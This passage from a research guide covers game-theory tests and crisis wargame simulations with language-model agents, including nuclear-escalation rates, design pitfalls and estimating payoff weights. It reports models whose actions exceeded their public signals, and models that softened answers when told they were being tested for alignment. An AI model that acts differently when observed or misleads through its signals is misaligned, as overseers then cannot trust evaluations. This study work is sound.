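Affonso's 2026 tournament is a better guide to newer models. It included ten cooperation games, among them four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The models saw the full history and knew how many rounds they would play. For each model, Affonso calculated how often it cooperated after the other player cooperated and after the other player defected.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
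|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 51% | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano defected 99% of the time after a defection, but this is little evidence of retaliation because it defected 98% of the time anyway. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of retaliation. It is 88 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 1 point for GPT-5 Nano.

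Even a large difference doesn't establish a positive β. In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting always gives a higher score in the current round, so an agent with no wish for revenge would also defect after a defection.

In the last round, by contrast, an agent that expects the other to cooperate gives up 2 points by cooperating, and the other gets 3 more. Under the κ shortcut, cooperating in that round requires a β above two thirds, although a norm cost of more than 2 would have the same effect. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth, so its earlier cooperation probably depended on there being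 a next round. A builder who tells agents when a crisis will end should expect some of them to change their behaviour just before it does.

The shortcut uses the same β for kindness and hostility, so a β above two thirds also predicts that the agent would give up 2 points to take 3 from a hostile opponent. Only a game that lets the agent give up points to punish an opponent can test that prediction.

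The two columns also don't separate the effect of an opponent's last move from the effect of its earlier moves. Many of the defections came from opponents programmed to defect often, so an agent may have been responding to that record rather than only to the last move. The nine most capable models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

Affonso's prompts follow the design that Akata and colleagues used in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models* (2023). They give the rules, then the history, then a choice between neutrally labelled options. Vallinder and Hughes summarise that study as finding that GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and worse in those where players have to coordinate.

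### Why the results disagree

Llama 3.3 70B appears in three of these studies and behaves differently in each. It contributed 94% of its tokens in the game with sanctions, but cooperated only 20% of the time in Affonso's games. In the $10 ultimatum game, it offered about 92% of the money when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person. Each result describes the model with a particular prompt in a particular game, so someone building a crisis simulation can't treat any of them as a trait of the model.

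Newer versions can also be either more or less cooperative than older ones. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3 among Google's Flash models. A builder who switches to a newer model partway through a project therefore has to repeat the tests.

The effect of reasoning also varies. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. The reasoning models from OpenAI and Google also punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts. But DeepSeek-R1 punished more than DeepSeek-V3 on behalf of others and less on its own behalf. Affonso found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated almost as often with extended thinking (39%) as without it (40%). The safest test uses the reasoning setting the agent will have in the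 crisis simulation.

Some models accepted smaller shares when the stakes were larger. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the DeepSeek model's minimum share fell from roughly 24% of $10 to 4% of $10,000, while the minimum hardly changed for GPT-5 mini and Mistral and rose slightly for Llama 3.3 70B. In all five of Gu's newer chatbots, the minimum fell as the stakes rose. The label on the opponent matters as well. When the proposer was a human instead of an AI, the minimum was about 6 points higher for the DeepSeek model and about 15 points lower for Llama 3.3 70B. An agent may therefore respond differently to "the government of Denmark" than to "another AI agent", even if the moves are identical.

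Memorisation is harder to deal with. These experiments are famous, and a model may have read about both the game and the usual human response. The prompt in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) even names "the Ultimatum Game". In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models rejected unfair offers more often after the experimenters induced sadness or disgust, as people do, but the paper suggests that the models may have learned this well-known effect from their training data.

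Araujo and Uhlig think that copying from the literature plays little or no role in their results, because the models' rationales don't point to it. This is weak evidence, since they also warn that rationales don't reliably show how a model reached its choice. However, the wide differences between models show that they aren't all reproducing the human average.

Changing the payoffs is a better way to check why an agent refuses than asking it for reasons. In the usual 80:20 game, the responder loses 20 by refusing and the proposer loses 80, so the κ shortcut favors refusing when β is above 0.25. If the responder still loses 20 but the proposer loses only 10, refusing requires a β above 2. An agent that refuses just as often in both games is probably following a rule about unfair offers, either recalled from the literature or adopted as a norm, so its refusals don't measure the weight it gives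 to hurting the proposer.

### A short test battery

Six small tests cover most of what a builder needs to know before running a crisis.

| Test | Result | What the builder can assume |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for both players' payoffs after each choice | Wrong answers | Nothing about motives until the prompt is fixed |
| Ultimatum offers from 5% to 50%, made by a player and then by a random device | Accepts everything | A general wish to retaliate is a poor explanation for a spiral |
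| | Refuses only the player's low offers | The agent reacts to intentions, so κ should reflect them |
| | Refuses both equally | Inequality aversion or a fairness rule fits better than β |
| Punishment of a hostile partner at several prices | Stops above a certain price | That price gives a rough value for β |
| | Punishes at every price | The agent is applying a rule, and a β term will fit it badly |
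| Punishment on another player's behalf | Punishes | Third states may join a dispute without having been harmed |
| A costly rule with no victim, first in private and then with observers | Complies in both | Some positive δ is plausible |
| | Complies only with observers | Reputation explains the restraint better than δ |
| A repeated game with one scripted defection and a known last round | Soon cooperates again | The running score for κ can fade quickly |
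| | Never cooperates again | The agent needs a long memory for hostile acts |
| | Defects only in the last round | Its restraint depends on the future |

Li and Shirado published prompts for both punishment games, which a builder can adapt by changing the ratio of points spent to points removed. If an agent gives up 6 points to remove 30 but won't give up 6 to remove 12, its β lies between 0.2 and 0.5. For the costly rule, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's traffic lights would work as a text task in which the agent loses a few points each time it waits. The repeated game needs a control in which the opponent never defects, because some models cooperate less over the rounds even without provocation.

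A limited number of runs can't show that a model never refuses a low offer. If a model accepts all of 100 low offers, its true refusal rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a crisis with 200 decisions, that rate would mean six acts of retaliation on average, and one may be enough to start a spiral.

The builder should run the games with the same model version, settings and role prompts as the crisis simulation, once in neutral language and once in the language of the crisis. The neutral version can be compared with published human results. If the agent accepts a poor offer from "Player 1" but refuses the same division from "a hostile neighbour", the wording is prompting the retaliation, and the crisis simulation should vary that wording too. A rough estimate of β from these games can guide the design, but the builder would need a separate test to find out whether the same value applies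 in a crisis.

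## Setting up the crisis simulation

A builder who knows how an agent plays small games still has to design the crisis, and that design can affect escalation as much as the choice of model. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models advising North Korea chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of their escalation answers, compared with about 10% for models advising the United States. That gap is wider than the one between the most and least escalatory models.

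### Three simulations with different results

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight agents, all using the same model, each run a fictional nation for 14 simulated days. Each day, every agent wrote down its private reasoning and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. An agent could take up to three actions a day and send any number of messages, and all the agents' choices took effect together the next day. Simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident.

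The researchers ran ten simulations for each of five models in each scenario. Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Military strength kept rising although the agents could disarm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear strike, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1–0.2% of their actions. GPT-4-Base, which lacked the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7% of its actions. Its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now outdated, but later researchers have reused the framework.

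Payne had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move before choosing a public signal and a private action. Claude's actions matched its signals in 84% of its low-level moves, but most of its higher-level moves went further than it had signaled. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time.

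The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each nuclear threshold.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 95% of games and the level of strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Strategic nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from random accidents that Payne built into the simulation, which replaced GPT-5.2's choices with harsher actions than it intended. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and no model used any of the eight options for making concessions.

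Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo, the norm against any use of nuclear weapons, did not impede escalation. The models mostly discussed tactical weapons as tools and treated all-out war, rather than first use, as the limit. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, since it kept trying to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrains people, or that the human taboo may be weaker than it looks because no leader has yet faced enough pressure to break it.

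Nuclear use was much rarer in the benchmark of Jensen and colleagues than in Payne's games, although both include GPT-5.2. Each of the benchmark's eight models chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, which is consistent with a taboo, but chose nuclear threats in 8–22%. Part of the gap arises because Payne's figures count games instead of decisions. An agent with a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons at each decision has a 32% chance of doing so at least once in 20 decisions. That is still far below Payne's figures, so the remaining difference must come from the models or the design.

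League and Dawson found restraint in a game with several turns. At first, the two sides in their border dispute, Red and Blue, set their own agendas, and they carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, the two sides again found ways to back out of the confrontation, this time without demonstrations. Then Red was told to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game went nuclear.

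### Objectives or training text

League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the objectives a game assigns. Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that it comes from the models' training data, an explanation they consider plausible but have not tested. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while far fewer works explain how to end a nuclear crisis or tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

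Neither training text nor objectives alone can explain the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 had the same training in all of Payne's games, yet it escalated much further in scenarios with a deadline. Objectives can't explain why different models behaved so differently in the alliance scenario, where Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two causes could also work together, if an instruction to win leads to threats because the training text associates threats with winning.

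League and Dawson say that a few runs of each version cannot settle the question. Even if three games with the objective all went nuclear and three without it did not, chance could explain the result. If the objective made no difference and three of the six games were going to go nuclear anyway, they would still split this cleanly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten. Unlike Payne's game, theirs also let players write their own moves, so the objective may not explain why the two studies' results differ.

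The proposed experiment would use one model version and one scenario, and vary whether the model is assigned its goals or chooses them, and whether it selects actions from a menu or describes them in free text. Testing every combination would take a few hundred runs in total and would show how much each of these design choices matters for that model. It would not test Panda and Reddie's explanation, because that requires comparing models that differ in little besides their training text.

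Rivera and colleagues tried removing the goals from their prompts. The average escalation score of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0 didn't change significantly, but GPT-3.5 took a significantly smaller share of violent and nuclear actions. With ten runs per version, they could easily have missed moderate effects on the average.

A builder should put the objective on a separate line of the role prompt and vary it. An objective such as "Resolve the dispute on your terms" makes a compromise look like failure, so an agent may seem to have a low norm-violation cost when it is only following the instruction. Versions with no objective, or with one that gives some value to a settlement, help separate the agent's norm-violation cost from the effect of the instruction.

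### Action menus and severity scales

A menu makes choices easy to count, but it can leave out what an agent would do without one. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and proposed something else. Across all four of the benchmark's subjects, at least one of two expert coders matched 28 of the 40 proposals to the menu option that the same model usually chose, so the menu covered most of what the models proposed. The clearest gap was in arms control, where models offered conditional cooperation all 14 times they rejected the menu.

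Conditional offers matter in a study of coercion because an offer such as "we will withdraw if you lift the sanctions" neither yields to a demand nor resists it. The target also needs a way to yield. The 27 actions in Rivera and colleagues' simulation include peace talks and disarmament but not accepting a demand, so an agent could yield only in a message. Payne's list of actions did include concessions, so the models' refusal to use them is more informative.

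The action descriptions can also bias an agent's choices. Rivera and colleagues told their agents that a full nuclear attack "can lead to territorial expansion", and that the target could ignore peace negotiations. Both statements are true, but they give the benefit of attacking and the drawback of negotiating. A builder can check for this bias by giving every action one benefit and one drawback, or by removing all benefits and drawbacks from the descriptions.

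Once the agents have chosen their actions, the researcher has to score how severe those actions are. Rivera and colleagues gave 60 points to a nuclear action, 28 to violent escalation, 12 to non-violent escalation, 4 to posturing, 0 to ordinary actions and −2 to de-escalation. One nuclear action therefore adds as much to the score as 15 acts of posturing, and 30 acts of de-escalation would offset it.

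Ranking models by their total on this scale can be misleading. In the scenario with no initial incident, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions and Llama 2 took both kinds. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions, most of them mild. Researchers should report the share of severe actions and the highest level reached alongside any total.

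A different problem with Payne's scale is that it places the threat of a strategic strike (850) above the use of tactical nuclear weapons (450). A model that jumps from conventional fighting to a strategic threat therefore passes the tactical-use threshold without using a nuclear weapon. Claude described one such threat as staying below actual nuclear use. If Payne's count includes such games, the 95% figure overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. Recording threats and uses on separate scales would avoid the ambiguity.

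### Turn order, memory and deadlines

Rivera and colleagues had all players move at once, as did Payne, who did so to make models anticipate their opponents instead of reacting to a move they had already seen. Neither study compared simultaneous with alternating moves, so they provide no direct evidence that turn order changes escalation.

Turn order changes what the data can show about retaliation. If two states impose sanctions in the same round, neither is retaliating, but in the next round the kindness term κ is −1 for both and each can see itself as the victim. With alternating moves, the second state sees the sanctions before it chooses, so its reply has a clear cause. This makes alternating moves better for measuring β, but simultaneous moves are better for studying what happens when each side misjudges the other.

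Memory affects how the agents judge each other. In Payne's simulation, the agents' memories of old moves faded, except when an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intention. This let models build a reputation and then exploit it. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large tactical nuclear campaign on the 19th. Gemini had just forecast only a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's pattern of signalling stronger action than it took.

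Memory made less difference in Rivera and colleagues' simulation. In one version, they removed the list of past actions, leaving only a daily summary of consequences. In another, they removed the nations' shared history. Neither change significantly affected average escalation. The older models they tested may have made little use of a long record, so a builder using current models should repeat the test, comparing a full transcript with a summary.

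Payne's results suggest that deadlines matter more. Of the 21 games, 12 had a stated deadline, and the other nine had none and could run for 40 turns. The table covers games between different models, except for the last two columns, which also include games a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Median highest level without a deadline | Median highest level with a deadline |
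|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | about 850 | about 850 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 175 | 900 |

The change in GPT-5.2's wins is weak evidence, because a swing that large would occur about 6% of the time if deadlines had no effect and the games were independent. The change in its actions is much stronger evidence, because it never went above 450 without a deadline and reached at least 450 in every game with one. Two deadline games ended with a nuclear strike on the last turn.

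However, each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, and those scenarios included a fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's. A builder can separate them by running the same scenario with a fixed end, no stated end, and a random end. What happens at the deadline also matters. A side that will lose everything on turn 15 has little reason for restraint on turn 14, but a side has much less reason to gamble if talks will continue after the deadline.

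### Language, framing and signs of a test

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. In the prompt, the adviser's leaders expected to win and the other side could not retaliate.

When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese runs. When its side was already winning easily, the rates were 40% and 0%. Language made little difference when a strike was the only way to avoid defeat, with rates of 97% and 90%. Five of the nine models showed no language effect and launched in most runs in every language. Switching from English to another language did not always reduce launches. When Gemini Pro 3.1's side was already winning, it launched in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese runs, and every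 French and Portuguese run.

A second experiment on Claude Sonnet separated the language of the prompt from the language the model was told to reason in. It used the scenario in which the model's side was already winning.

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese prompt | 80% launched | 7% launched |

Most of the difference came from the reasoning language. The prompt in the top row is the same English text apart from the instruction, so a poor translation can't explain the drop from 93% to 37%. Without the instruction to write out its analysis, Claude Sonnet launched in only 40% of English runs, so including that instruction is a design choice that can also change escalation.

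Researchers can also add a framing prime, a passage that draws attention to one aspect of the scenario, as Adl and Williams do in the Greenland simulation. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear threats and nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and didn't change significantly for the other five models. Because they added the sentences together, they can't tell which one mattered.

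Telling a model that it is taking a test has a larger effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario set the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost to either high or low. Half the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values."

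That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. With the sentence, civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of the 20 models and the chance of success had the largest effect on the other eight, down from 17 without it. After adjusting for the narrower range of answers, Chupilkin found that the chance of success and domestic support had lost influence, while the overall weight on civilian victims had not changed significantly.

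The lower scores are better explained by the models giving less weight to what they could gain than by a larger δ, though a researcher could not tell the two apart from the scores alone. Few simulations announce a test so directly, but words such as "evaluation" or "academic simulation" could have a similar effect. A builder should run the crisis with and without these words and compare the estimated weights as well as the escalation rates.

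### Who judges the outcome

A crisis simulation needs a way to decide what each move does. Rivera and colleagues used fixed rules to update each nation's economy, military and other measures, then had GPT-3.5 summarise the consequences for all the agents. They chose GPT-3.5 to save money and expected the choice to make little difference. It could matter, though, because GPT-3.5 had the highest escalation scores of the four safety-trained models when it was used as a player. If its summary describes a military exercise as a provocation, the agents may respond to that word more than to the exercise.

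The rule for ending the game also matters. All of Payne's games produced a winner, which may have given the models less reason to settle. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which decisive victories were rare and nuclear use was usually limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining under severe damage.

The safest approach is to let fixed rules decide material losses and to use a model to judge only the events that the rules can't cover. The builder can then have a different model and a person judge a sample of the same moves. Rerunning the original judge is not enough because, as League and Dawson point out, all runs of one model share its biases. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes borrowing the adjudication practices of traditional wargames to improve evaluations that use AI judges.

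### Simple changes that reduce escalation

Experimenters can deliberately lower escalation through some design choices. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the no-incident scenario of Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They changed either its temperature, which controls how random its output is, or a few lines of the prompt.

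| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Reflect on balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Reflect on ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | −57% |

A 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. When prompted to reflect on de-escalation, the agents took no nuclear actions.

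These are large effects from small changes, but they come from one model and ten runs per version. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so an agent that gave up everything would have looked like a success. The temperature result needs particular care because severe actions are rare, and a less random model may choose them less often simply because it gives its most likely answer more often, even if its underlying preferences are the same. A researcher who wants to compare weights across conditions should therefore keep the temperature fixed.

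### A safety case before policy use

Because so many incidental choices affect escalation, there is a strong argument for requiring a safety case before such a simulation informs policy. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Industries such as nuclear power and aviation use them. In *Shall We Play a Game?*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) distinguish casual wargames from the serious ones that experts use. Only the serious kind would need a safety case.

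A ministry might want a simulation to help it choose between a public ultimatum and a private warning. The safety case would have to show that the safer option stays the same when the model, the language, the judge or the order of the listed actions changes. It would also have to show that the agents understood the actions and that people respond similarly in comparable situations. If the ultimatum looks safer than the warning in English but more dangerous in Japanese, the ministry shouldn't use the simulation to choose between them. It could still use the simulation to find possibilities that its planners had overlooked.

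Elbaum and Panter think calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because officials already use the models and simple controls can reduce escalation. This is an argument against a ban, but officials still need evidence that the controls work in the system they will use.

Panda and Reddie make the more basic objection that games played only by models provide data about models but little about conflicts that people control. League and Dawson agree about human conflict but expect people and AI systems to make more decisions together, which makes the models worth studying in their own right. A safety case therefore has to state whether the simulation stands in for people or for an AI adviser.

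### Crossing norm-breaking with intent

Testing whether a broken norm makes retaliation stronger requires an addition to the design described so far. A researcher can hold the material harm fixed and vary whether the act that caused it broke a norm and whether the harm was intended or accidental. The outcome measured is the victim's next move.

Suppose State A supplies gas to State B under a treaty. In every version, deliveries stop for a week and State B loses $200 million. Either a technical fault closes the valve or State A's government closes it to pressure State B. The treaty either allows interruptions of up to ten days or forbids them entirely. The scenario presents all of this as established fact. State B then chooses from a menu that includes doing nothing, asking for compensation, cutting its own exports to State A and moving troops to the border.

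The percentages below are invented escalation rates for State B.

| | The treaty allows the interruption | The treaty forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault closes the valve | 10% | 20% |
| State A closes it deliberately | 30% | 60% |

If State B responded only to the loss of money, all four rates would be the same. If it responded only to intentions, the rows would differ but the columns wouldn't. Here, a treaty breach adds 10 points after an accident and 30 points after a deliberate act. The 20-point difference between those effects is the interaction. It would support a model in which a breach makes a hostile act seem more hostile, as when κ went from −1 to −2 in the threat game.

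A deliberate breach may also lead State B to expect another, so the scenario should say that the pipeline will close permanently the following week and that the two states have no other dealings planned. To check that the agents understand the four versions, a separate copy of the model should answer whether the stoppage in each version was deliberate and whether it broke the treaty. A fifth version with no interruption shows how often State B escalates without provocation.

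Researchers also need to choose whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or in odds before they see the results. In the table, the breach multiplies the odds of escalation after an accident by 2.25. The same multiplication after a deliberate act would give a rate of about 49%, which is 9 points more than addition predicts, even though the breach has the same effect on the odds in both rows. Many models of choice work with odds, so a small interaction in percentage points may not appear in the payoff function.

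### How many games the design needs

A researcher needs about 62 independent games per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between escalation rates of 10% and 30% at the 5% significance level. With ten games per condition, the researcher would usually miss the difference.

An interaction needs more games because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. The approximate number per condition is

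n = 7.85 × [the sum of p(1 − p) over the four conditions] / D²

where p is the escalation rate in each condition and D is the size of the interaction. The number 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For the rates in the gas example, the sum is 0.70 and D is 0.20, so the experiment needs about 138 games per condition, or 552 in all. If the interaction were only 10 points, it would need roughly 560 games per condition.

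Counting every action as a separate observation doesn't solve the problem, because one attack can provoke a series of others. If a game contains m actions with an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)r] independent actions. For 14 actions with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Measuring only the victim's next move avoids this, because each game then provides one observation.

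It also reduces the computation each game needs, because the researcher can script everything up to the interruption and ask the model for a single answer. But 138 runs of one gas dispute give a precise result for that dispute and don't show much about other disputes. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues use the scenario rather than the answer as their unit of analysis. A better experiment would spread the runs over many disputes and present each dispute in all four versions. Each version should still run more than once, since 24% of their escalation prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear answers over five identical runs.

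None of these published simulations has used the two-by-two design. Payne's random accidents come close, but only the side that had the accident knew about it, so the victim could not respond to any stated difference in intent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) evaluates whether models avoid norm-violating decisions in a military crisis, not how the victim responds to a violation. In their survey experiment on a pilot's death, Dafoe and colleagues questioned people, not models, and did not separately vary whether the act was lawful.

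## Estimating the weights from the agents' choices

A crisis simulation records every situation an agent faced and what it chose. Researchers estimate δ, β and the other weights from this record using inverse game theory, which looks for payoffs that would explain the observed choices, rather than predicting choices from known payoffs as ordinary game theory does. In the usual version, which *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) sets out, each combination of actions has known features, such as a material gain or a flag for a broken treaty, and the weights on those features are unknown.

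### From payoffs to probabilities

Agents don't always take the action with the highest payoff. If a researcher assumed that they did, a single contrary choice could give the whole dataset a probability of zero, as *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)* (2022) points out. Researchers therefore usually assume the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely but never certain:

P(a) = exp(λ·u(a)) / Σ exp(λ·u(b))

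The sum runs over every action b on the menu, and λ is the choice precision. When λ is 0, the agent picks at random, and as λ grows, it picks the best action more and more reliably. With only two actions, the rule reduces to

log-odds of a threat = λ·[u(threat) − u(offer)]

where the log-odds is the natural logarithm of the threat's probability divided by the offer's.

The likelihood of a set of weights is the product of the probabilities those weights give to each choice the agent made. Suppose an agent makes a threat in 30 of 100 games. Weights that imply a 30% threat rate make this record nearly five million times as likely as weights that imply 10%. A computer adjusts the weights until it can't raise the likelihood further. Adl and Williams use this method to get five weights from the frequencies of their agents' actions.

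The weights are easier to estimate when an agent's choices are somewhat inconsistent. If an agent threatens in all 100 games, we can infer only that it scored the threat higher. If it threatens in 70, we can also estimate how much higher, relative to the noise in its choices. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy responses make payoffs easier to learn when one side commits first and the other responds.

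The softmax rule exactly describes the choices of a language model that answers with a single token (a word or part of a word). *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the model's internal scores for the possible tokens act as payoffs and the temperature setting acts as the amount of noise. A crisis agent usually writes an analysis before it chooses, and the analysis differs from run to run, so the researcher has to estimate λ instead of taking it from the temperature setting.

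The rule also implies that adding a third action leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged. Buchanan and Foster gave twelve models a choice of investments and found that this was often untrue. Adding an option that was worse in every way, or moving an option up or down the list, could change how strongly a model preferred one of the others. Weights estimated from a menu of eight actions may therefore not hold for a menu of 30, even for the same model and dispute.

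### Several explanations for one increase

Suppose an agent chooses between an offer and a threat, and a change to the scenario raises the share of threats from 10% to 30%. The log-odds of a threat rise by 1.35, from −2.20 to −0.85. Let λ and α both be 1, with the offer worth 0 and the threat worth 3 − δ. The 10% rate then implies a δ of 5.20. Each row of the table changes one thing, keeps the rest fixed, and produces the same rise.

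| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-violation cost δ | 5.20 | 3.85 |
| Material gain from the threat | 3 | 4.35 |
| κ, if β is 0.45 and the threat costs the other side 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Value of obeying an instruction to be tough | 0 | 1.35 |
| Choice precision λ | 1 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the agent's preferences are unchanged, but it chooses less consistently, which moves the rate of a rarely chosen action closer to 50%. A framing prime that mentions coercion could work through any of these changes, and we can't tell which from the two threat rates. More games under the same two conditions would give a more precise estimate of the 1.35 rise but wouldn't help explain it.

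### Features that vary separately

An agent with two actions provides one log-odds per situation, so estimating four weights requires at least four situations. The features also have to vary separately. If every profitable threat is also illegal, no number of situations will separate the weight on profit from the weight on illegality.

Suppose threats rise from 10% to 30% when the researcher raises the gain from a threat from 3 to 5 and changes nothing else. With λ fixed at 1, the two extra points raise the log-odds of a threat by 1.35, so α is about 0.67. The original 10% rate then gives a δ of about 4.2. With 100 independent games in each condition, the 95% interval for δ would run from about 2.5 to 6.

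This δ includes everything besides the payoff that deters the agent from making threats, because every threat so far broke the norm. A third condition, in which a treaty permits the threat, can separate the norm cost from a general reluctance to make threats. If the whole 4.2 were a norm cost, the agent would choose a permitted threat 88% of the time. If it chooses one only 40% of the time, the norm accounts for 1.8 and the general reluctance for the other 2.4. The researcher can vary the other side's last move and the wording of the role prompt in the same way.

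*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) extends this idea by having an outsider pay the players different amounts for different actions and infer their payoffs from how they respond. The method doesn't require the players to be in equilibrium. It assumes they learn from experience, so it fits agents that remember earlier games better than agents that start each game afresh.

### A fixed scale

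λ multiplies every weight, so doubling λ and halving all the weights leaves every probability unchanged. A careful agent playing for low stakes looks the same as an erratic one playing for high stakes, as Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, explain. Researchers have to fix the scale by convention, for example by setting λ or α to 1 or by making the weights add up to 1.

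The choice of convention affects what researchers can compare. Suppose λ is fixed at 1, and one model has an α of 1 and a δ of 3 while another has an α of 2 and a δ of 6. Both would break the norm for any gain above 3, but the second would do so more consistently. Someone who compared only their δ values would wrongly conclude that the second model respects the norm twice as much. Comparing the ratio δ/α avoids this mistake, although the ratio becomes unstable when α is close to zero. Virk and colleagues show that assuming the wrong overall scale makes all the estimated weights too large or too small by the same factor but leaves their ratios correct.

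### What the agent expects others to do

In the threat game, a coercer that makes a threat gains 3 if the target yields and loses 2 if the target resists. If the coercer expects 20% of targets to resist, the threat is worth 2 − δ to it, where δ is the norm cost, and a threat rate of 10% implies a δ of 4.2. If it expects half to resist, the same threat rate implies a δ of 2.7, and if it expects 90%, a δ of 0.7. An error in the assumed forecast therefore leads to an error in the estimated norm cost.

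The most common assumption is quantal response equilibrium, in which every player follows the softmax rule and correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each action, including by mistake. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) explains it clearly. Under this assumption, the researcher can use the observed rate of resistance as the coercer's forecast. The assumption is convenient but hard to justify when the coercer has never met the target before.

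Other researchers choose a forecast themselves. In a bluffing game, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) assumed that players initially expect a 40% chance of a challenge and then update that estimate by a fixed formula. Its payoff formula also includes a bonus for bluffing that the real game didn't award. The paper acknowledges this weakness and describes the resulting λ as a summary of fit that depends on these choices.

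It is often impossible to infer from an agent's moves alone what it expects the other side to do, so it is safer to tell the agent what rule the other side will follow, or to ask for its forecast before it moves. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) notes that in many standard games the same action is consistent with several depths of reasoning about the other player, and it designs games in which each depth leads to a different action.

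### What researchers have proved

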